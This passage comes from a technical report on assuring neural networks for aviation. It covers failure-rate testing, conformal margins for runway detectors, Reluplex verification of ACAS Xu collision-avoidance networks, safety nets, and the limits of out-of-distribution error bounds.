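| 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years of continuous flight |

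A fleet shortens the calendar time. Ten thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would accumulate 3 billion hours in a century.

A network that just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per approach, has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 approaches without a failure. A network with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. A single failure raises the number of approaches needed to about 474,000. Simulators can run that many, but the bound then applies only to simulated images, and extending it to real ones requires separate evidence.

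### The argument of Butler and Finelli

Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no one can test life-critical software for long enough to measure failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹. They also argued that the known shortcuts don't work.

Butler and Finelli found that models that extrapolate from the history of debugging, in which failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, still need far too much test time to support a claim at these levels. Redundancy reduces the testing only if the programs are known to fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 approaches and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Testing each one takes 3,000 failure-free approaches, while testing the pair directly takes 3 million. But confirming independence means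 observing how often both fail together, which also takes 3 million approaches.

The standards for conventional software avoid the difficulty by not requiring a failure rate, but Pai expects authorities to require one for trained networks. The network need not meet 10⁻⁹ alone, since designers can add monitors and backups, as they would in any critical system. But a less demanding target for the network is justified only if there is good reason to believe that its backup won't fail in the same conditions.

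Uncorrelated accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that two runway detectors will fail independently. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) compared how well two detectors' boxes overlapped the true runway in each picture and saw no clear correlation. This is encouraging for ordinary pictures, but both detectors did well on nearly all of them, so the result mostly reflects small differences between good answers. It provides little evidence about whether low sun on a wet runway would make both fail at once, particularly as both had learned from the same data.

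### Why frames are not trials

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 5,400 frames in a three-minute approach, so 56 approaches yield more than 300,000. If the network gets every frame right, the rule of 3/n seems to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵.

Suppose the network fails throughout one approach in every hundred, perhaps because of glare. There is a 57% chance (0.99⁵⁶) that none of the 56 approaches is one of these, in which case the team would collect 300,000 frames without an error from a network that fails a thousand times more often than claimed. The 56 approaches without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5% per approach.

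The correlation formula from the discussion of data sets also implies that a whole approach counts as a single trial if the network's errors on it always occur together. Scattered errors are less serious because a tracking filter can bridge one bad frame among good ones. The errors that remain after filtering persist from frame to frame, so it makes sense to define failure for the whole approach and count approaches. Even approaches are not fully independent if they share an airport, a camera or a week of good weather.

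### Conformal prediction

A failure rate does not tell the rest of the aircraft how far to trust a particular answer. Conformal prediction attaches a margin to each output, and Galibert and colleagues list it among the analyses that should supplement generalisation bounds. For a runway detector that draws a box around the runway, a simple version has these steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and set aside n labelled pictures that it has not learned from, called the calibration set.
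2. For each picture, calculate a score for the error, such as how many pixels the runway sticks out of the predicted box.
3. Choose the share α of misses that is acceptable, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the margin.
5. In operation, widen every predicted box by that margin.

With 99 calibration pictures and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 12 pixels, the system widens every box by 12 pixels.

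The proof needs only one assumption. The n calibration scores and the new score must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to decide when to issue an alert, states the result as

P( s_new ≤ s_(k) ) ≥ k/(n + 1)

where s_(k) is the k-th smallest calibration score. In the example, the new score is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%. Nothing in this depends on the size of the network or the shape of its errors.

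The method guarantees coverage but not accuracy. An inaccurate network gets a wide margin, and a box that filled the whole image would always contain the runway. The method also needs enough calibration data. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n and there is no finite margin. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ therefore requires at least 99,999 independent calibration samples.

### The runway experiments

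Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which they trained on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD. In their landing system, the detector's box determines which part of the image goes to a second network that finds the runway's corners. If the box cuts off corners and leaves fewer than three visible, the aircraft's estimated position becomes unreliable.

A box has four sides, so the researchers calculated a margin for each and allowed each side a quarter of the total miss rate, which they set at 30%. They tried a fixed margin in pixels and a margin proportional to the size of the box. They ran the conformal experiments on the remaining 20% of a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic pictures. The table also gives mean average precision (mAP), a standard score out of 100 in which a detection is correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The researchers'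 variant, C-mAP, also requires the predicted box to contain the whole runway.

| Detector | Coverage (target 70%) | Average margin per side (pixels) | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, unadjusted | not reported | 0 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed margin | 77.1% | 8.8 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional margin | 75.9% | 12.2 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, unadjusted | not reported | 0 | 98.1 | 1.3 |
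| YOLOv6, fixed margin | 75.7% | 7.0 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional margin | 73.9% | 9.9 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

The unadjusted detectors score close to 100 on mAP, the usual measure, but close to zero on the measure that matters to the next network, which requires the box to enclose the whole runway. A team that reported only mAP would have missed this problem. The low score is plausible because, if each side of a box is equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the runway's edge, and the sides err independently, all four fall outside in only one picture in 16.

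Coverage exceeded the target in all four cases. The researchers attribute this to their deliberately cautious way of dividing the miss rate between the sides. With about 460 pictures, each coverage figure is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the table isn't enough to determine which version is best.

This demonstrates the method well but falls far short of the evidence needed for a landing aid, because a target of 70% allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. A lower miss rate requires wider boxes, which make the corners harder to place accurately. The amount of data also limits the miss rate. Even if all 2,315 test pictures were used for calibration, the method could not guarantee a miss rate below 4/2,316, or about 0.17%, because it sets four separate margins.

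A landing system needs a limit on the error in the aircraft's position, not in a bounding box. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts an idea from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses more satellites than it needs and checks whether their measurements agree. The method uses points on the runway in place of satellites to calculate a protection level, which is a probabilistic limit on the error in each of the aircraft's three position coordinates and three angles. The limit remains valid even if the check misses faulty measurements, but only for the kinds of fault the calculation allows for. If the network locks on to a parallel runway of the same size, the points it returns could agree perfectly with each other, and the check could miss the error.

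### What the guarantee averages over

The coverage figure is an average over the calibration sets that a team might have drawn. With 99 pictures and a target of 90%, about 6% of calibration sets produce a margin whose true coverage is below 85%. An aircraft keeps the margin from just one calibration set. A larger set makes such a shortfall less likely.

The second average, over conditions, is more serious. In the earlier example, where 1% of runways have snow, the network can miss every snowy runway and still meet a 99% coverage guarantee exactly, provided it covers all the others. Similarly, if one airport accounts for 0.5% of all approaches, a detector can fail on every approach there and still satisfy the guarantee, which would leave crews based there with no coverage.

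The fixed margins in the runway experiments show a milder form of this. For YOLOv5, the left and right margins add up to about 21 pixels. This makes the box around a distant runway 10 pixels wide about three times the runway's width, but barely enlarges the box around a near runway that fills much of the image. The average can therefore combine high coverage at long range with poor coverage at short range. A proportional margin changes the balance between the two but does not guarantee coverage at each distance.

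Certification already uses averages, since the FAA's targets are average rates per flight hour. Snow, however, is not a random event for the people on board, because the crew know about it before departure. When it snows at an airport, every aircraft bound there also faces the higher failure rate at the same time.

The remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition, which gives a guarantee for each. This is practical for dry, wet and snowy runways. Four-sided boxes with a 1% miss rate need at least 399 independent pictures per surface, which a team can collect. Doing the same for every combination of ten ODD parameters is impossible, because there are far too many combinations to collect enough pictures for each. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method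 can guarantee a miss rate for each individual picture and still give useful margins when inputs are continuous. Someone therefore has to choose the groups, and they will not include a condition that nobody listed in the ODD.

Exchangeability can also fail because of how a team collects its data, for example if many of the calibration points come from the same flight. Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, calibrated a system that steers an aircraft's fuel probe into a drogue, a basket trailing behind the tanker. They note that real data often violate exchangeability, and they give a formula for the coverage this can cost:

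coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) · Σ d(Z, Zⁱ)

Z is the whole sequence of data, Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new point and the i-th calibration point swapped, and d measures how different their distributions are. If swapping does not change the distribution, the guaranteed coverage is not reduced. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the sum in practice, so they relied on the coverage they observed. Their best controller guided the probe through the centre of the basket in 45 of 50 simulated attempts, compared with 34 for a standard controller. But that controller combined the conformal margin with a second margin for the aircraft's motion, so the improvement does not test the coverage guarantee itself.

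## Formal verification, robustness and the collision-avoidance example

Formal verification checks whether a network can fail on any input in a stated set, however rare that input is, whereas statistical guarantees limit only how often it fails on average. The best-studied case in aviation is a group of small collision-avoidance networks. They suit formal verification well, for reasons that mostly do not apply to networks that process camera images of a runway.

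### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a frozen network f, a set S of inputs and a property P, and tries to prove that

f(x) satisfies P for every x in S

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in S whose output violates P. If it shows that there is none, P holds for all of S, including the infinitely many inputs that no test would reach. If it runs out of time, we still don't know whether P holds.

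A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It outputs z when z is positive ("on") and zero when z is negative ("off"). Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, which Valot and colleagues used on their helicopter network, is the method that needs the least computation. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large at once.

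Case splitting recovers that fact. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Here, fixing the state of one ReLU also fixed the other. In general, n ReLUs can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

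Better bounds reduce the number of splits. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which proves the property without splitting. Verifiers such as DeepPoly use sloped bounds like these. Other tools start with such bounds and split only where the result is still too loose.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

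ACAS Xu is the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used a probabilistic model of encounters to calculate the best advice in advance and stored it in lookup tables. The table for turns takes up more than 2 GB, while recent versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Researchers chose nine values for the time and trained a separate network for each combination of time value and previous advisory, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5° per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3° per second). The system selects the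 advisory with the lowest score.

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. If each layer has 50 of them, a network has about 13,300 weights and biases. At four bytes per value, all 45 networks take about 2.4 MB, which is consistent with the under 3 MB that Katz and colleagues report.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if a network gives good advice at every point tested, it could still give bad advice between those points.

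### What Reluplex proved about the networks

Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It starts with values that violate some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. For the tiny network above, suppose the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y of at least 0.5:

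1. Set every value to 0. This violates the requirement on y, so raise y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so raise h₁ to 0.5.
3. The ReLU for h₁ is now wrong, because its input is still 0. Raise the input to 0.5.
4. That input is x itself, so x must be 0.5. The other ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0.

Every constraint now holds, and the answer is x = 0.5. Reluplex found it without splitting any ReLUs. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times without success. On the ACAS Xu networks, the researchers found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

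In a first comparison on eight simple queries, Reluplex solved each one within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within the four-hour limit. The main study then checked ten properties. In the table, "Clear" means the clear-of-conflict advisory.

| | Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
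| 2 | For the same intruder, "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, "clear" is not the best | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | For a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away, "clear" is not the best | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | For a near intruder from the left, "strong right" is the best | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
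| 6 | For a distant intruder, "clear" is the best | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, a strong turn is never the best | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after "weak left", the best is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | For a near intruder after "weak right", "strong left" is the best | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | For a far intruder, "clear" is the best | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

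Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. This was an advance over earlier dedicated tools, which had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

The two violated properties had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output contradicted the lookup table. Earlier simulations had shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so any proof about the old network would have to be repeated for the new one.

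Property 2 failed because it was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they can score "clear" as the worst choice even when the intruder is far away. The developers judged this acceptable. Verification can therefore expose a badly written requirement, but someone still has to decide whether the error is in the network or the requirement.

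### How much a proved property covers

The proofs are narrower than the short descriptions in the table suggest. Property 5 is about a near intruder approaching from the left, but its formal version covers only relative headings within 0.005 radians (0.3°) of exactly opposite, which is less than a thousandth of all headings. Property 6, on distant intruders, has the same restriction.

Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away, with both aircraft flying at 960 ft per second or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3° per second would have almost no effect in that time. The proof is correct, but we learn little from it about encounters in which the advice still matters. Property 7 covers nearly the whole input range of its network, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

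Even a proof covering every input would apply to only one advisory at a time. Avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories, how the aircraft responds and what the intruder does. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, note that researchers usually verify these networks in isolation, and propose properties for the whole loop of network and aircraft. Other researchers have proved some closed-loop avoidance properties for the simplified systems HCAS and VCAS.

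### Later tools and other small networks

The ACAS Xu properties are now a standard benchmark and form part of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows users of a commercial engineering package how to verify all the competition's properties for these networks, a task that required a research prototype in 2017.

The tools have also found faults in other aviation networks. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used a verifier called Venus to work out when two Boeing systems operate safely, and to produce counterexamples where safety could not be guaranteed. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with another verifier, Marabou. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. But it did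 not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is arguably more dangerous.

Marabou can also measure a margin instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used it to find how far an input to networks that detect satellite faults can change before the output becomes unstable.

In ForMuLA, a study published in April 2023, EASA and the supplier Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could support learning assurance. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. They checked the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. For example, an increase in a bearing's measured wear should not raise its estimated life.

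The study is useful because engineers can state such properties without knowing the correct answer for each bearing. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the network, which is now a public benchmark. However, a wrong estimate on the ground has much milder consequences than wrong advice in flight, and EASA concluded that the tools still need to scale better. The study's check on whether the data covered the ODD was also simple. According to Stefani and colleagues, it compared only mission patterns with operating environments, and people judged the result visually from a plot.

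Collins has since developed a formal method, outlined by MathWorks, as an alternative to the statistical bounds on generalisation. It suits networks that approximate a known function of a few bounded inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one, using smaller regions where necessary.

A one-input example shows why this can work. Suppose neither the network nor the true function changes by more than 2 per unit of input, and their difference is 0.01 at the centre of a region 0.01 wide. No point in the region is more than 0.005 from the centre, so the difference is at most 0.01 + (2 + 2) × 0.005, or 0.03. The number of regions multiplies with each added input, which limits the method to small problems.

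Cofer makes the same distinction and considers even Level A within reach for networks whose inputs are a few well-defined numbers rather than images. Formal proofs, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing could justify the claim that such a network has no unintended behaviour. EASA is more cautious and will at first exclude Levels A and B.

### Safety nets

If a trusted table already exists, engineers can combine it with the network in an arrangement called a safety net, instead of proving that the network is always right. They compare the two in advance and store the table's answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored exceptions first and uses the network only if the input is not among them.

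An earlier version from 2021 divided a simplified ACAS Xu problem into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. For each box, verifiers checked whether every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. Boxes that failed or remained undecided went into the safety net. The checks covered every point inside the boxes, but only for one value of the time input and one speed for each aircraft.

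In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach for HCAS and VCAS. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored each error. The best of the network designs they tried had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
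| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a workstation | 20 µs | 46 µs |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, even if the network is poor. A worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. The team therefore used all the data for both training and testing. This is acceptable here because the network only has to compress a known table and every grid point can be checked, but it would normally be a serious mistake.

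Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net helps to meet 11 of EASA's objectives, including those on generalisation bounds, stability and robustness. For generalisation, the argument is strong at the grid points, where the combined system makes no errors relative to the table, but much weaker between them. The system moves each real encounter to the nearest grid point before looking up the answer, whereas the original software interpolates between neighbouring points. HCAS has grid points every 9° of bearing, so this can move an intruder by 4.5°, or about 3,100 ft sideways at a distance of 40,000 ft. The researchers left a guarantee for the points in between to future work.

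The claim about stability also goes too far. Agreement with the table shows that the advice is as intended at each grid point, but not that it stays the same when a sensor reading changes slightly. Near the border between two advisories, a little noise can change the advice even if every table entry is right. A separate analysis would have to show whether such changes are harmless.

The team compares its results with the 4 GiB needed for a purely table-based implementation of ACAS X, but this overstates the memory savings because HCAS and VCAS cover only a small part of that problem. Because the grid is fixed, a plain list can store the best advisory at each point as one byte, in order, without the coordinates. Such a list would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. It would give exactly the same advice as the safety nets in less than half the space for HCAS and less than a sixth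 for VCAS.

The HCAS networks alone take up more space than the plain list. For VCAS, the exceptions take up nearly all the space, at about 280 bytes each in the team's software. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list with one byte per advisory. But half a byte is enough to distinguish the nine advisories, and a list packed that way would take about 17 MiB.

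The case for the method therefore depends on larger tables, where a plain list would not fit. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each of the 40 networks. If the networks were still right at 99.65% of these points, and each exception took 21 bytes for five coordinates and an advisory, the exceptions alone would take about 3.5 GB. To fit them into 512 MB, the networks would have to be considerably more accurate or the format much more compact. The researchers describe their result as a demonstration of the method, not a size estimate for a certified system.

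A safety net also requires a trusted answer for every input and few enough inputs to check them all. Collision-avoidance tables meet both conditions, but a landing camera can produce too many different images to check, and not all of them have a trusted answer.

### Pictures of runways

No formula describes the set of all possible pictures of a runway, so an engineer cannot give that set to a verifier. The usual substitute is local robustness. The engineer takes one picture x and defines S as all the pictures x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ε:

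|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

For a classifier, robustness means that its answer stays the same throughout a given set of inputs. Katz and colleagues checked this on an ACAS Xu network at five points, with input changes of up to five sizes. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest change (0.01) and about four hours for the largest (0.1). They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks.

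For a landing network, the property could be that no predicted runway corner moves by more than 0.5 pixels. This alone does not show that the predictions are right, since a network that is consistently wrong is also robust. But if the measured error on the original picture is 1.2 pixels, the proof shows that the error is at most 1.7 pixels for every picture in S.

Small pixel changes represent sensor noise reasonably well but most other disturbances badly. Suppose the grass beside a runway has a brightness of 80 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the runway 180. If camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, the pixels along the runway's edge change by 100. A proof for ε = 2 does not cover such shifts, which occur continually as an aircraft approaches. Raising ε to 100 would cover them, but would also include many images in which the runway is unrecognisable.

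A team also cannot cover the ODD by collecting many local proofs. Covering every possible picture of just ten pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, would take 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) sets with ε = 0.01. Most of those pictures would never occur in flight, but nobody can state exactly which ones to leave out.

Modelled effects offer a better route for some conditions. A change in brightness and contrast turns each pixel into

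x′ᵢ = c·xᵢ + b

where c and b are the same for the whole picture. The verifier can treat c and b as the inputs and the formula as an extra first layer of the network. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels then has two inputs instead of 65,536. This also makes the result more precise. A unit that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour is unaffected by b, because b cancels. A calculation that let each pixel vary separately would miss this and give a bound that is too loose.

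Camera position and angle are harder to handle because each pixel depends on them through perspective, and also on everything visible in the scene. A team can train a second network, a generator, to turn a position and an angle into a picture, and then verify the two networks together. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen ranges. It cannot show whether real approaches look like those pictures, and synthetic training data raises a similar question.

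Network size is the other obstacle. A single convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, has over a million ReLUs if it uses 16 filters on a 256 × 256 pixel picture. That is about 3,500 times as many as in a whole ACAS Xu network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, so the type of layer is no longer a barrier in principle. The number of ReLUs is still a barrier, although many of them keep the same state throughout a small enough set of inputs and need no splitting.

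This leaves formal methods with a limited role in EASA's objectives for vision networks. LM-11 concerns how much the result of training varies, which a proof about one finished network cannot show. LM-12 concerns stability across the whole ODD, but a local proof covers only images close to one input image. For LM-13, on adverse conditions, EASA suggests using optimisation tools to search, as an attacker would, for small changes that make the network fail. Developers can add the altered images to the training data and retrain. Searching for such counterexamples is probably the most practical use of formal methods at present, because they are useful even when a full proof is out of reach.

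### Rounding errors between the proof and the aircraft

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds, and the verifier may too. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

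The main risk is that the verifier wrongly reports that no counterexample exists. This error is much harder to notice than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. One remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The researchers left this for later work.

The aircraft's computer adds its own rounding, and as the helicopter weight estimator showed, even a compiler setting can change a network's output. A proof can allow for this if it includes a margin. Suppose a verifier proves that the score for "clear" is always at least m higher than the best score, and that each score on the aircraft differs from the verified one by at most d. In the worst case, the score for "clear" falls by d and the other rises by d, so on the aircraft

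difference between the scores ≥ m − 2d

With m = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the difference is at least 0.008, so the property still holds. If the verifier proved only that "clear" is not the best, without a margin, two nearly equal scores could switch order. The limit d must also hold for every input in the set, so comparing the two versions on a sample of inputs is not enough.

EASA lets applicants skip the analysis of differences between the workstation and the aircraft's computer (IMP-07) if they verify all of the model's properties on the aircraft's computer. A safety net's list of exceptions is reliable only if the installed networks make the same errors as the ones on the workstation, and a near tie between two advisories could make their outputs differ. Verifying a safety net on the aircraft's computer is feasible, because running all 36.5 million VCAS grid points again at 46 µs each would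 take about 28 minutes, or about two days on a flight computer a hundred times slower.

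## Why behaviour outside the training distribution resists a bound

Statistical guarantees cover inputs from the same distribution as the test data, and formal proofs cover sets of inputs that engineers can specify. A landing camera will also produce images that neither covers. A developer can bound the network's error on those images only by assuming something about conditions for which nobody has data.

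### Familiar and unfamiliar, inside and outside the ODD

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes the ODD from the set of inputs that resemble the training data. An input can be inside or outside each, which gives four cases. The examples below assume a network trained on LARDv2, with an ODD of clear-weather approaches to major airports.

| | Resembles the training data | Does not |
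|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A clear approach to a runway much like those in training | A clear approach to a major airport whose surroundings look like nothing in training |
| **Outside the ODD** | An approach slightly outside the permitted cone, which the training pictures happen to include | An approach in a thunderstorm at night |

Two mismatches between the training data and the operational design domain (ODD) come from how Bougacha and colleagues built their data set. They started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 that had poor satellite imagery, but a landing aid approved for all major airports would still be used at those 40. They also labelled runways seen from just outside the approach cone, so a network may have been trained on views that its ODD excludes.

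For familiar inputs inside the ODD, the test score is good evidence of how often the network makes mistakes. Outside the ODD, a simple rule based on the aircraft's position, the time or a weather report can often reject the input. Rejecting a familiar input this way limits the crew's use of the system without reducing safety.

The dangerous case is an input that lies inside the ODD but is unlike the training data. Every listed parameter is within its range, so a check against the ODD accepts the image, and the rest of the aircraft relies on the network's output even though no test covers such an input. This can happen because the ODD omits a parameter, as with the "novelty" data of Kaakai and colleagues, or because the data set has no examples of a listed condition, such as snow.

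The line between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is also unclear. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) asks how to treat a new combination of known features. If a network was trained on wet runways at noon and dry ones at dusk, is a wet runway at dusk unfamiliar? This question comes up often because even a short list of conditions allows many combinations. The scenarios in *AutoODD* (2025), for a system that detects other aircraft, allow 1,440 combinations of time of day, clouds, background, season and weather.

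### Two networks with the same evidence

Suppose network A places every runway corner correctly in all the training and test pictures, none of which contain snow. Network B gives the same answers as A, except that it moves each corner by 100 pixels in pictures with snow. Both networks have the same test score, generalisation bound and conformal margins. Any method that calculates a bound on the snow error from this evidence must give both networks the same bound, so it has to be large enough for B. The same argument applies if B moves each corner by 500 pixels or more, so the evidence gives no useful bound.

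Probably no sensible training program would produce B, but that is an additional assumption and needs its own support. Milder versions of B are quite plausible, such as a network that relies on a simulator's colours.

Collecting unlabelled pictures of the new conditions does not solve the problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved this with points evenly spaced along a line. A learning program receives the odd-numbered points, all correctly labelled "no", and the even-numbered points without labels. The correct labels for the even points could be all "yes" or all "no", and the program's data would be the same in both cases, however many points it received. Whatever it predicts for an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates on the even points in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of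 them is 50% or more.

The example even satisfies "covariate shift", the common assumption that an input has the same correct answer in the old and new conditions. No point occurs in both conditions, so the assumption holds but does not constrain the answers at the new points. It is similarly weak for camera images, because exactly the same image almost never occurs twice.

### Smoothness and the choice of distance

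The points on the line are a problem because the correct answer can jump between neighbouring points. Limiting how fast both the correct answer and the network's answer can change removes this problem, as in the one-input example of Collins's region-by-region proofs. The general form of that calculation applies to any measure of distance.

Let f be the network, g the correct answer, x a new input and x₀ the nearest labelled one. The distance between x and x₀ is r, and the error at x₀ is e. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can change per unit of distance. With L₁ for the network and L₂ for the correct answer:

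|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − g(x)| ≤ L₁r + e + L₂r

error ≤ e + (L₁ + L₂)r

LARDv2 pictures are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, so turning the camera by one degree moves a distant runway near the centre by about 15 pixels. Suppose L₁ and L₂ are both 15 pixels per degree, and the network is off by 1 pixel on a labelled picture. If the camera turns by 0.1°, the bound is 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4 pixels, twice the two-pixel tolerance. To keep the bound within two pixels, every view must be within 0.033° of a labelled one. Far from the runway, the LARDv2 ODD allows headings from −24° to 24°, and covering that range would take about 720 labelled pictures with everything else held fixed. The dataset has ten pictures per distance band for each runway, and these also vary in position and attitude.

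The bound is pessimistic because a good network's answer changes with the runway's position, and the two changes mostly cancel. But a team cannot rely on that cancellation without assuming that the network is right.

L₁ is also hard to obtain. Multiplying together the largest possible amplification of each layer gives a safe upper bound, but 20 layers that each at most double a change give a factor of about a million. Testing many pairs of inputs gives a smaller number, but L₁ may exceed it.

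For pictures, the main difficulty is choosing how to measure the distance between them. The usual choice is the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel brightness. Suppose a picture 1,024 pixels square shows a distant runway that is 10 pixels wide, 20 pixels tall and 100 brightness levels lighter than the grass around it. Moving the runway 100 pixels sideways changes 400 pixels by 100 levels each, a distance of 2,000. The correct corners move by 100 pixels, so L₂ is at least 100/2,000, or 0.05. If the whole picture instead becomes 10 levels brighter, no corner moves, but the distance is 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, about five times as large. The L₂r term alone is then at least 512 pixels, half the width of the picture.

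Distance in ODD parameters has a clearer physical meaning, but it leaves out everything the ODD does not list. Teams can also compare the network's internal values, but this can fail through feature collapse, in which the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same internal values as a familiar one. Valentin proposes testing for feature collapse by withholding part of the data from training.

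### A bound for shifted data

A developer could instead assume that the new distribution is not very different from the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known bound of this kind, for yes/no classifiers. Leaving out a term for limited samples, it is

ε_new ≤ ε_old + ½d + λ

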